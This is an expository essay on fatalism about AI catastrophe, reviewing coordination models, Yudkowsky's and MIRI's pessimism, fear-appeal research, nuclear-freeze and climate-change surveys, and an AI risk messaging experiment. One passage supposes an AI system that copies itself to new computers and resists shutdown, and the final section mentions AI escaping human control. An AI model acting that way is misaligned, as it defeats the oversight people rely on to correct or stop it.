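Suppose 500,000 people want a law on AI, and legislators would pass it if 200,000 of those people wrote to them. If they all expect the others to write, they may all write, and then the law passes. If they all think the cause is hopeless, nobody writes and the law fails. Both expectations come true, and the fatalists never find out that their pessimism caused the failure.

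Something similar can happen between governments. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal rivals and *C* at 5, a state does better by pausing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than about 20%, and by racing if it thinks the chance is lower. Two governments that both dread a catastrophe could therefore race into one because each was sure the other would never stop. Treaties and inspections can help prevent this by giving each side reason to trust the other.

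One person who gives up fatalism can't change such an outcome alone, since each of the 500,000 needs 199,999 others to write as well. It helps people to know how many others agree, so polls that find majorities in favour of slowing AI are useful, even though they can't show that a slowdown would work.

But hope does not always help. If *C* were only 1, each government would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would pause. Confidence also will not align an AI system if researchers don't know how to do it. Fatalism can be self-fulfilling only where success is possible and depends on enough people expecting it.

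### Extreme pessimists who keep trying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, accepts much of the fatalist's argument. In an essay on "death with dignity", published on 1 April 2022, he put humanity's chance of survival close to zero. He wrote, in a passage Grace quotes, that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the essay, concludes that any overstatement was slight, although the essay's date and title suggest a joke.

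Yudkowsky nevertheless told readers to keep working. He thought they would probably fail to save the world, so he suggested that they aim to improve its odds and take pride in that. He measured success by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts equally. Going from odds of 1:999 to 2:999, which raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2%, therefore counts as much as going from 1:2 to 1:1, which raises it from 33% to 50%.

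The same improvement in the odds thus raises the chance of survival far more when that chance is middling than when it is tiny. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity is in this middle range, where extra effort is most valuable. But even when the chance is tiny, the extra 0.1 of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, so a person who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism could still have a good reason to act.

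Yudkowsky also warned against desperate schemes. Some people defend a plan that almost certainly won't work by saying that everybody is doomed otherwise, but he thought such plans usually waste resources or do harm. He recommended staying realistic and being ready to take advantage if things turned out better than expected.

MIRI later put more of its effort into politics, and in January 2024 it expected policy and communications to become a higher priority than research (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "if" in the title matters because they campaign for an international agreement to ensure that nobody builds it. They also don't think there is plenty of time. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger, says that recent progress seems to have brought within reach AI that can do anything a human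 can do.

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic but not fatalistic. They expect humanity to fail unless it changes course, and they are trying to persuade it to change.

### When would the fatalist be right?

The fatalist would be right if the danger were real and no remaining measure could reduce it. This might happen if somebody released a catastrophically dangerous AI system that could copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down. According to Barnett, a report by the research organisation RAND considered countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might not be enough. Fatalism would also be justified if anyone could train such a system on an ordinary computer and nobody knew how to make it safe or defend against it.

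It is hard to know in advance that nothing can be done. The fatalist has to rule out a long delay and also smaller gains, such as a better alignment method, stronger defences against biological weapons or an extra year for research. If any of these would reduce the risk even slightly, something can be done.

Sometimes something can be done, but a particular person has no good reason to do it. The only available measure might be as likely to increase the danger as to reduce it, or its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. The person might also have no influence, perhaps because her government ignores its citizens and she has no way to reach anyone else. She would be right not to campaign, but it would not follow that nobody else should.

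Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so it may already have passed, but the fatalist can't be sure that it has. If a supporter of the invented campaign thought there was a 90% chance that it was already too late, and that the original figures applied only if it was not, she should divide the expected benefit by ten. That would still be 160,000 lives saved on average.

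## Does fear move people to act when they see no remedy?

A warning about an AI catastrophe may frighten even someone who thinks nothing can prevent it. The fear might push her to act anyway, or it might make her stop listening. Researchers have studied both reactions since the 1950s in experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing a danger. A typical experiment gives some smokers a frightening message about lung cancer and others a milder one, then compares how many intend to quit.

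One of the best-known theories of how people react to frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The model predicts that frightened people who see a remedy will use it, while those who see none will try to get rid of the fear instead.

### Where the model comes from

Witte built on Rogers's (1975) protection motivation theory, which divides a fear appeal into three parts: how bad an event would be, how likely it is, and how well a protective response would work. The reader's judgements of these parts determine whether her attitude changes. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy, the reader's belief that she can carry out the response. They gave 153 student smokers invented essays that varied how likely and how serious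 smoking-related illness was, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and how well smokers could control the habit.

Rogers's theory belongs to a family of theories that explain action by what people expect from it and how much they value the result. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* describes one in which motivation is zero if either the expectation or the value is zero. A fatalist expects no measure to work, so she would have no motivation to support one. But this doesn't explain why some frightened people refuse to think about the danger at all.

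Witte drew on the work of the psychologist Howard Leventhal, who in 1970 distinguished between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. Leventhal could not specify when people would do one and when the other. Witte argued that it depends on whether they believe in a remedy.

### The model step by step

Suppose a teacher reads Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. In the model, she first judges the threat. If she decides that people always exaggerate the dangers of new machines, she becomes complacent. She feels no fear and gives the message no more thought, whether or not a remedy exists.

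Witte uses radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer, to illustrate this outcome. In 1988 American authorities said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded, because people did not think radon threatened them.

If the teacher does take Hubinger seriously, she becomes frightened and makes a second judgement, about whether a remedy would work and whether she can carry it out. When a message doesn't tell her, she relies on past experience and what she already believes. If she thinks that a treaty could limit AI and that voters could get governments to sign one, she tries to reduce the danger, for example by writing to her representative. Witte calls this danger control, and it corresponds to a demand for action.

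Now suppose she is convinced that no country will ever stop. She can't reduce the danger, so she reduces her fear, which Witte calls fear control. She may deny the danger by telling herself that Hubinger's figure is only a guess, or avoid the subject by switching off the news. She may also turn against the message and decide that its author is trying to manipulate her.

Fatalism is the belief that leads her to fear control. If she then succeeds in denying the danger, she has become complacent, and a pollster could not easily tell her apart from someone who never took the warning seriously. The model is less useful for explaining fatalists who stay calm without denying anything, such as the Live Science reader who was thankful to be old.

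Witte adds that a more frightening message makes people more willing to act only while their confidence in the remedy outweighs the threat. Past the critical point, where the threat starts to outweigh their confidence, they give up and start managing their fear. Someone with moderate confidence may therefore act on a mild warning but give up after a frightening one.

This part of the model is hard to reconcile with opinion on AI. No threat is more severe than extinction, so under the model anyone who also thought it likely would need enormous confidence in a remedy to avoid giving up. Many of the most frightened people should therefore deny the danger or reject the message. Yet most of the Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about human survival also supported compulsory safety standards. However, this group would not include people who had already talked themselves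 out of their fear.

### What happened in the experiments

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the results of more than 100 articles to estimate the average effect of fear appeals. Stronger appeals did more to change attitudes (r = 0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15) in the recommended direction. The correlation r is 0 if the strength of the appeal makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the result. These effects are small. The strength of the appeal accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

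Stronger appeals also produced more defensive responses such as denial and avoidance (r = 0.20), and people who responded defensively were less likely to accept the advice (r = −0.18). Both results fit Witte's model.

But the model also predicts that frightening people helps much more when they trust the remedy than when they don't. Allen and Witte found no significant difference of this kind, though they had few studies to test it with. When messages gave people little confidence in a remedy, frightening ones still persuaded them more than mild ones. Allen and Witte nevertheless told health campaigners that strong fear appeals work only alongside an equally strong message about the remedy, which goes further than their results.

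*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a larger meta-analysis of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Its measure of effect is d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The overall effect was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

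| What the researchers compared | Samples | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals with comparison groups | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Only appeals with a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Only appeals without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Only appeals for a one-time act | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Only appeals for a repeated act | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
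| Strong fear with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An efficacy statement assures people that the remedy works, that they can carry it out, or both. Fear appeals with such a statement were about twice as effective as those without one. But appeals without one still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This contradicts a common summary of Witte's model. For example, ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* says that frightening health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

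Individual experiments varied widely around these averages. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment, a frightening message had no effect on people's intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). But when Wurtele and Maddux urged women to exercise in 1987, their frightening message had a very large effect without any efficacy statement (1.42).

Strong fear did not clearly backfire either. Neither meta-analysis supported some older theories that moderate fear works best because people turn away from anything more frightening. In the larger one, strong and moderate fear had about the same effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough that strong fear could be somewhat better or worse.

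Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested predictions from terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to explain why people dismiss warnings of extinction. One was that messages mentioning death would work better if researchers measured the response after a delay. None of the predictions held, so this research gives little support to the idea that thoughts of death make people complacent about AI.

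### No remedy mentioned, or no remedy at all?

People who hear a message that doesn't mention efficacy may still believe the danger has a remedy. By Tannenbaum and colleagues' definition, a fear appeal recommends an action. A smoker who sees a horrifying picture of a lung still knows that she could quit, even if nobody assures her that quitting works. So the 154 samples without an efficacy statement probably included few people who thought, as a fatalist does, that nothing would help.

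*Threatening communication* (2013), a meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, comes closer to testing the fatalist's situation. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and only six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). If the same is true of AI, frightening a fatalist will not change what they do, and neither will assuring a complacent person that a treaty would work.

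There are only six studies, but their design suits the question better than that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who mostly compared experiments whose messages included efficacy statements with experiments whose messages did not. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Tannenbaum and colleagues also combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are usually easier to change. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), a review of six meta-analyses, likewise concluded that information about how to cope matters more than information about the threat.

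So the evidence supports telling people about a remedy, but it is mixed on whether fear without one helps a little or not at all. Such fear could even do harm, since Tannenbaum and colleagues list the meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok among those that found negative effects.

Experiments may also make fear look more persuasive than it is in ordinary life. Allen and Witte point out that participants usually had to pay attention to the message, whereas television viewers can change channel. Under Witte's model, changing channel is one way people avoid a frightening subject, so an experiment that prevents it could miss much of the avoidance. Most of the evidence is also about short-term effects, because people in 194 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples responded on the same day they saw the message.

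### When a partial remedy feels useless

Many measures would reduce the danger from AI without removing it. If a treaty cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, some people might think mainly about the remaining 9% and feel the treaty was pointless. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, studied a similar reaction in charitable giving. Pseudoinefficacy is the illusion that one's help is ineffective, which can arise when people can help some of those in need but not others.

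Two earlier studies suggested the idea. In one, clean water could save the lives of 4,500 refugees, and people were less willing to send it to a camp of 250,000 than to a camp of 11,000. In the other, people gave less to a starving child when they learned that millions of others needed food.

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with very small numbers. They paid 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each to complete a survey, then showed them an appeal from Save the Children. Students who read about one child were willing to give 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children, only one of whom would receive the money, were willing to give 20.2. But the second group did not know which child would receive it, and that uncertainty may have put them off.

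Later experiments specified which child would receive help, but asked about feelings instead of donations. In the largest, 543 Americans rated how much "warm glow" they would expect from helping, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when the child was shown alone, 50.8 when there was one other child who could not be helped, and 47.1 when there were six.

Bad feelings seem to cause the drop in warm glow. When Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six other children with neutral shapes, warm glow did not fall significantly. When they used unpleasant pictures that had nothing to do with the child, it fell about as far as with the children. So participants were not just calculating that they could help only a small share of those in need.

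Being unable to help some people is no reason to refuse to help others. Västfjäll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, adding a second child who is too far away to reach. Nobody would think the second child was a reason to let the first drown. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, which reports related experiments, found that some participants helped less after learning about children they couldn't help, while others became more determined to help the rest.

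AI differs from these cases because a treaty that lowered the risk of extinction would improve everyone's chances and leave nobody out. But if unrelated pictures can spoil the satisfaction of helping, dread of the remaining risk might do the same. A person could then accept that a treaty would reduce the danger and still feel that supporting it was futile. More evidence that the treaty works might not change that feeling much, since she already believes it does.

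Describing the benefit as a proportion might help more. Västfjäll and colleagues cite a study in which people supported an airport safety measure more strongly if it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk than if it would save 150 lives. Saving all 150 is better, but 98% sounds close to perfect. Similarly, "prevents a tenth of the danger" may sound better than "cuts the risk from 10% to 9%", although both describe the same treaty.

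### From personal health to international treaties

Most research on fear appeals is about things people can do to protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues had 202 samples on health and only 13 on the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was similar, at 0.24, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to other public problems, let alone AI.

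A woman who goes for cancer screening can benefit even if nobody else goes. But a treaty on AI would protect her whether or not she had campaigned for it, so fear gives her less reason to campaign for the treaty than to want it, and she may be tempted to leave the work to others.

Self-efficacy should also matter less than it does in health campaigns. A smoker may need convincing that she can quit, but almost anyone can sign a petition about AI, so doubts about collective efficacy are more likely to hold people back. Witte's model could include collective efficacy in the second judgement, but Tannenbaum and colleagues counted only statements about self-efficacy and response efficacy, so their results can't show how much collective efficacy matters.

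If their findings carry over, fear should be better at getting people to act once than at keeping them involved. Fear appeals were about twice as effective for one-time acts, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. A frightening message might get people to sign a petition but lead few of them to campaign for years.

Witte's categories also need changing before anyone applies them to politics. Witte classes nuclear reactor accidents as a danger that people dread but feel they can do little about, and treats angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, along with denying or ignoring the danger. But protesters might get the reactor closed or made safer, in which case they are dealing with the danger. A researcher who used these categories unchanged could count people marching for a limit on AI as having given up.

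Another of Witte's examples fits AI better. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure people that their countries' reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know how to prevent accidents and how radiation exposure affects people. Governments and power companies would have to carry out many of those measures, so people can want to hear about a remedy even when they can't apply it themselves.

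## What did fatalism do to action on nuclear war and climate change?

Nobody can prevent a nuclear war or stop climate change alone, so these dangers resemble an AI catastrophe more closely than smoking does. In surveys on both subjects, people who thought nothing could be done usually did less than people who thought something could. But surveys can't easily show whether the belief or the inaction came first, and experiments have had mixed results on whether gloomy messages discourage people.

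### Supporting a freeze and doing nothing

*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Campaigners wanted a "nuclear freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their weapons. By 1982, polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, although about as many suspected the Soviet Union would not honour it. If both figures describe the same public, at least six in ten wanted a treaty they suspected the other side would break. Similarly, many Americans now want rules on AI but expect government policy to fall short.

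Few supporters of a nuclear freeze did anything to bring it about. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that most people did not write to officials, give money to campaigns or even sign petitions. In June 1982 an estimated 750,000 people marched through New York for nuclear disarmament. *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985) points out that this record crowd was perhaps a third of 1% of the US population.

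Some people who took no action on nuclear war had not despaired. Fiske notes that most people pay little attention to any political issue, and adults reported seldom worrying about nuclear war. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and believed she could do nothing to change it. The friend admitted she was afraid if asked, but otherwise went on with her life.

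### Preventing a war or surviving it

In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw studied how the few people who acted on the threat of nuclear war differed from everyone else. They looked at antinuclear activists and at survivalists, who prepared for a war by building shelters, storing food and planning evacuations. Fiske's review and *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) both describe the results, which the table combines with Fiske's evidence about the general public.

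| Group | Could people prevent a war? | Would they survive one? | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Writing to Congress, giving money |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Building shelters, storing food |
| General public | Less confident than activists | No | None |

The survivalists were fatalistic about war itself but not passive. They thought they could survive it, so preparing for it seemed worthwhile. Most other people expected to die in a nuclear war and were less confident than the activists that anyone could prevent one. An AI fatalist is in much the same position, since no shelter would protect her from a system capable of killing everyone.

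The activists thought nuclear war was more likely than the general public did, and they worried about it more. They tended to believe that citizens had a duty to work against it, even though they blamed governments for the threat. Survivalists also thought war was fairly likely, but said they were not worried. They felt that they had little control over their lives in general, and they blamed war on historical forces.

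Smaller studies found a similar pattern. Darland compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 non-activists. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and would be more severe, and they had more confidence that political action could work. Most of the comparison group were students on a course about social movements, and the activists were nearly nine years older on average, so the samples were hardly typical. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a survey of 116 people, found that those who believed citizens could reduce the risk of nuclear war reported more distress about it.

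That last result fits another finding in Fiske's review. Some people, whom researchers called "altruistic fatalists", thought that nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, so they concentrated on doing good in the meantime. They reported little anxiety, which is hard to explain with Witte's model of fear appeals.

None of these surveys can show that hope turned people into activists. Someone might join a local group out of curiosity, see a full hall, and only then conclude that citizens have power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article advises campaigners to use this effect by offering people an easy first step, such as a petition. Many psychologists who studied the subject were also activists, and *People's reactions to nuclear war* warns that they may have overestimated how much others agreed with them.

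### Concern and despair among teenagers

Worry and hopelessness about nuclear war were nearly unrelated in annual surveys of American students in their last year of school, which Diamond and Bachman (1986) analysed in *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*. Powell (2023) explains in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* that students were high in "nuclear concern" if they often worried about the risk of nuclear war, and high in "nuclear despair" if they thought that nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not come through hard times.

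Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less interested in both and more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life. A survey that asked only how much young people feared nuclear war would have combined two groups with opposite attitudes to politics, and polls that ask only about fear of AI could do the same.

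Despair in this sense is a prediction about the future, so it differs slightly from fatalism, the belief that nothing can change the future. Its link with low self-esteem suggests another explanation for the students' lack of interest in politics. A teenager who feels worthless may both expect the worst of the world and avoid politics, without either causing the other.

### A frightening film with no remedy

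On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, on the American network ABC. Overpeck writes that nuclear freeze campaigners organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win support, while defenders of deterrence feared that it would overwhelm the public. The film showed in detail what a nuclear war would do, but gave viewers no clear way to prevent one. If fear without a remedy makes people give up, this audience should have been a good group in which to observe it.

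Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. Their feelings about nuclear war had also become more passive. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

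So people became more pessimistic about what they could achieve but more willing to try. Perhaps the film frightened them enough to outweigh their lost confidence, or perhaps they still had enough confidence to act. Many of the changes also occurred among people who had not watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and controversy affected everyone. But without a group that had heard nothing about the film, it is hard to separate its influence from that of other news.

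Other researchers found smaller effects or none. Adams and colleagues (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, telephoned Americans nationwide on the night the film was broadcast, 510 before it and 418 after. Support for a nuclear freeze did not change, nor did opinions about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant change favoured President Reagan. The share of people who refused to say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%.

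Fiske's summary of the early studies reports that the film had essentially no effect on people's confidence in their own political influence, which contradicts Schofield and Pavelchak's finding. Timing may explain some of the difference from the telephone survey, because people questioned within hours of a film have had little time to discuss it or brood over it. The telephone survey also interviewed different people before and after the film, so it was more likely to miss a small change than a survey that returned to the same households.

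In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) set out to test the idea that a film without a remedy would weaken people's intention to stop nuclear war. The 63 students who completed questionnaires before and after watching it felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. This doesn't show that they intended to act, but it gives no sign that they had stopped caring.

Comparing people who watched the film with people who did not can be misleading, because they chose whether to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that those who felt more control over political events were more likely to see the film. Seeing it had no measurable effect. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, frightening messages increased activism among women and reduced it among men, so an average for the whole group could have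 hidden both effects.

The film did not paralyse the public, but people took only modest action afterwards. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, checked messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new campaign against nuclear weapons. Some viewers did call an antinuclear telephone number or contact Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group. But Fiske reports that they mainly wanted information, and that people thought less about nuclear war after several weeks.

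### What campaigners offered people to do

Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. Smoke and dust from burning cities would block the sun, and crops would fail across much of the world. According to Powell, Sagan warned readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. Since they could not prepare to survive a nuclear war, their only option was to help prevent one. In a box headed "Something you can do", *Parade* suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders and promised to deliver the letters.

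Powell finds a striking mismatch between the worst disaster in history and the suggested remedy, which was to write two letters. The suggestion may even have reminded readers how little power they had. Campaigners on AI face the same problem when they warn of extinction and then ask people to email a legislator. The email might be worth sending, but it may look absurdly small unless they explain how it could lead to a law.

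According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the nuclear freeze campaign drew in millions of people in 1982 because it offered "credible hope". Three years later, many had lost faith in the freeze. Some found other approaches, and others stopped being active. Explaining their involvement by hope is an interpretation rather than a measurement, and people leave campaigns for many reasons. But it is consistent with the surveys, in which people who acted commonly believed that war could be averted.

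Antinuclear campaigners toured the country describing what a bomb would do to each town they visited. According to the same article, a heckler at one of these talks made a similar point: "We know all that, but what can we do?"

### Constructive hope and false hope about climate change

People may be hopeful about climate change because they see others cutting emissions or because they trust God to look after the planet. In April 2013, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked Americans who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce global warming. Of the 435 who answered the question about hope, 17% said they had none. The most common reasons for hope were that people were making an effort (16%) and that awareness was growing (15%).

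Of the 469 people who answered about their doubts, 25% said people didn't care enough or had other priorities, and 18% mentioned greed or money. Only 6% said it was too late. Most doubts were about whether people would act, rather than whether action could work.

The researchers used these answers to write statements for a second national survey in December 2013, and analysed the replies of 1,310 people. They left out anyone who was very sure that the world was not warming. The statements measured four beliefs:

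- Constructive hope is the belief that people can and will reduce the problem.
- False hope is the belief that nature, God or technology will solve it, so there is no need to worry.
- Constructive doubt is the worry that people won't do enough.
- Fatalistic doubt is the belief that people can't solve the problem, for example because it is already too late.

People also said whether they supported six policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide, and how likely they were to do things like sign a petition if someone they liked and respected asked them. The table shows how strongly each belief was linked to policy support and intention to act, holding the other three beliefs constant. For instance, people whose fatalistic doubt was one standard deviation higher scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on intention to act.

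| Belief | Link with policy support | Link with intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| False hope | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | −0.25 | −0.29 |

Doubt therefore did not always discourage people. Those who worried that others were doing too little were slightly more willing to act themselves. Constructive hope was also more strongly linked to intention to act among people with more constructive doubt. A person has a reason to join in only if they think success is possible but not certain.

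Fatalistic doubt is an imperfect measure of fatalism. One of the four statements used to measure it was that it was already too late to do anything, but another was that humans can't affect global warming because "you can't fight Mother Nature". A person could agree with the second because she thought the warming was natural and harmless. People with fatalistic doubt also tended to have false hope (r = 0.64), so many of them may have been complacent rather than despairing. Some of the weak support for policies probably came from people who didn't see a serious problem.

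Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, analysed two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay to address it. This suggests the pattern is not only American. But here too, fatalism could be an excuse for not paying rather than the reason people don't pay.

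### Experiments with gloomy and hopeful messages

Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire warnings conflict with a belief that the world is just. Someone who believes that people generally get what they deserve will find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer for other people's emissions, and may doubt the warning instead.

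*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a first experiment in which 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news article about global warming. Half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other half with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith that science could deal with it, according to the association's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*.

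In the second experiment, researchers strengthened some participants' belief in a just world, then showed everybody two alarming videos, including one in which a train speeds towards a small girl. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that the people whose belief had been strengthened were then 29% more sceptical about climate change and less willing to reduce their carbon footprints. This shows that the same gloomy message can affect people differently depending on what they already believe. It doesn't show that a hopeful video would have worked better, since everyone saw the same videos.

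Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that good news can also weaken motivation. People who were told that efforts to cut carbon emissions were making progress saw less risk, felt less distressed and were less motivated to reduce emissions. This does not contradict Feinberg and Willer's result, because the Berkeley students read about solutions that people could still adopt, while Hornsey and Fielding's participants read that things were already improving.

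In the largest test, the effect of gloomy messages depended on what researchers measured. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of engaging people with climate change on more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share climate information on social media, but led them to do less of a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of the task, so more hopeful messages did not reliably increase effort either.

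Experiments that tried to raise hope have together given only partial and inconclusive evidence that hope makes people engage more with climate change. In two other experiments, imagining a better society indirectly increased people's willingness to take collective action by making them hopeful. In one of the two, imagining a terrible society also increased it indirectly, by making them afraid. Experiments that test a single message can't show how fear affects people over the longer term, and Troy (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describes an active debate among specialists over whether a steady stream of it keeps people motivated or overwhelms them.

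### When hope helps

Most of these results make sense if hope can change two separate beliefs, one about whether a remedy would work and the other about how great the danger is. A headline such as "A treaty could halve the danger if governments sign it" gives readers more confidence in a remedy without making the present danger seem smaller, so they have more reason to press for the treaty. "Governments have already halved the danger" is also hopeful, but it makes the danger seem smaller, and readers may reasonably conclude that others have the problem under control.

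Hope in the second sense can be accurate and still reduce action, so "false hope" is not quite the right name. If governments had halved the danger, some people would be right to turn to other problems. Hope becomes a problem when it goes further than the facts. In Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, a psychologist warns that hoping for change can make people see possibilities that aren't there, and that feeling better about a problem does not solve it.

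People can also act without much hope. Interviewers at a climate march asked participants what gave them hope that people could reduce global warming. Some said they had none and were marching out of duty. Others had arrived without hope but became hopeful when they saw how many people had come.

### Where AI differs

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and antinuclear activists had unusually concrete images of war, such as burning buildings and people screaming. Climate campaigners can point to heatwaves and storms. An AI catastrophe has no precedent. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal was a real incident, but it was far smaller than a catastrophe. Campaigners on AI therefore have to rely on scenarios, which are easier to dismiss as science fiction, so they may have to overcome more complacency before fatalism becomes the main obstacle.

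AI is also changing faster. The freeze campaign gained millions of activists in 1982 and had lost many of them by 1985. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a public that took three years to organise would have to keep revising its demands.

Speed also makes "it is too late" a more serious claim about AI than about climate change. Climate damage comes in degrees, and even late emissions cuts prevent some warming, so it is seldom true that nothing can help. Extinction is all-or-nothing, so people can only reduce its probability, and once somebody has released an AI system that nobody can stop, it may be too late even for that. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear war, which has to be prevented before it starts.

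Another difference is that billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI, with chips from a handful of factories. This should make action on AI seem more achievable, because governments could regulate it by controlling far fewer organisations. But concentration can also make ordinary people feel powerless, because they can't change AI's course by altering what they buy or how they travel. They have to influence a company or a government, as antinuclear campaigners did.

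Finally, AI has no agreed technical remedy that campaigners can point to, as climate campaigners can point to wind turbines, because no method of aligning superintelligence has been proven. Telling people that researchers are bound to find one would resemble the survey statement that science and technology will solve climate change, and people who agreed with that statement tended to support climate policy less. The nuclear freeze suggests an alternative, since it required no invention and supporters only had to believe that two governments could agree to stop and to check on each other. An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI would likewise depend mainly on politics and inspection, so campaigners could offer it to people who have given up on alignment.

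## What happens when AI risk is presented as solvable or as hopeless?

Frightening and hopeful articles about AI have both made people more willing to support regulation. Frightening articles make the danger seem greater, and in the one experiment that compared the two, they also increased support for a pause more. But nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI in which the messages differed only in whether people could still avert the danger. It is therefore still largely unknown how the public responds to hearing that the situation is hopeless.

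### A frightening article and a hopeful one

The closest test is an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran with 1,200 Americans in 2023 for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned them to read one of three articles or to a control group that read none of them. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only the dangers. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce those dangers. The mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

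| What Roniger measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How great the risk from AI seemed | The fear article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three articles raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fear article raised it most |
| Intention to read and talk about the risks | The fear and hope articles both raised it slightly |

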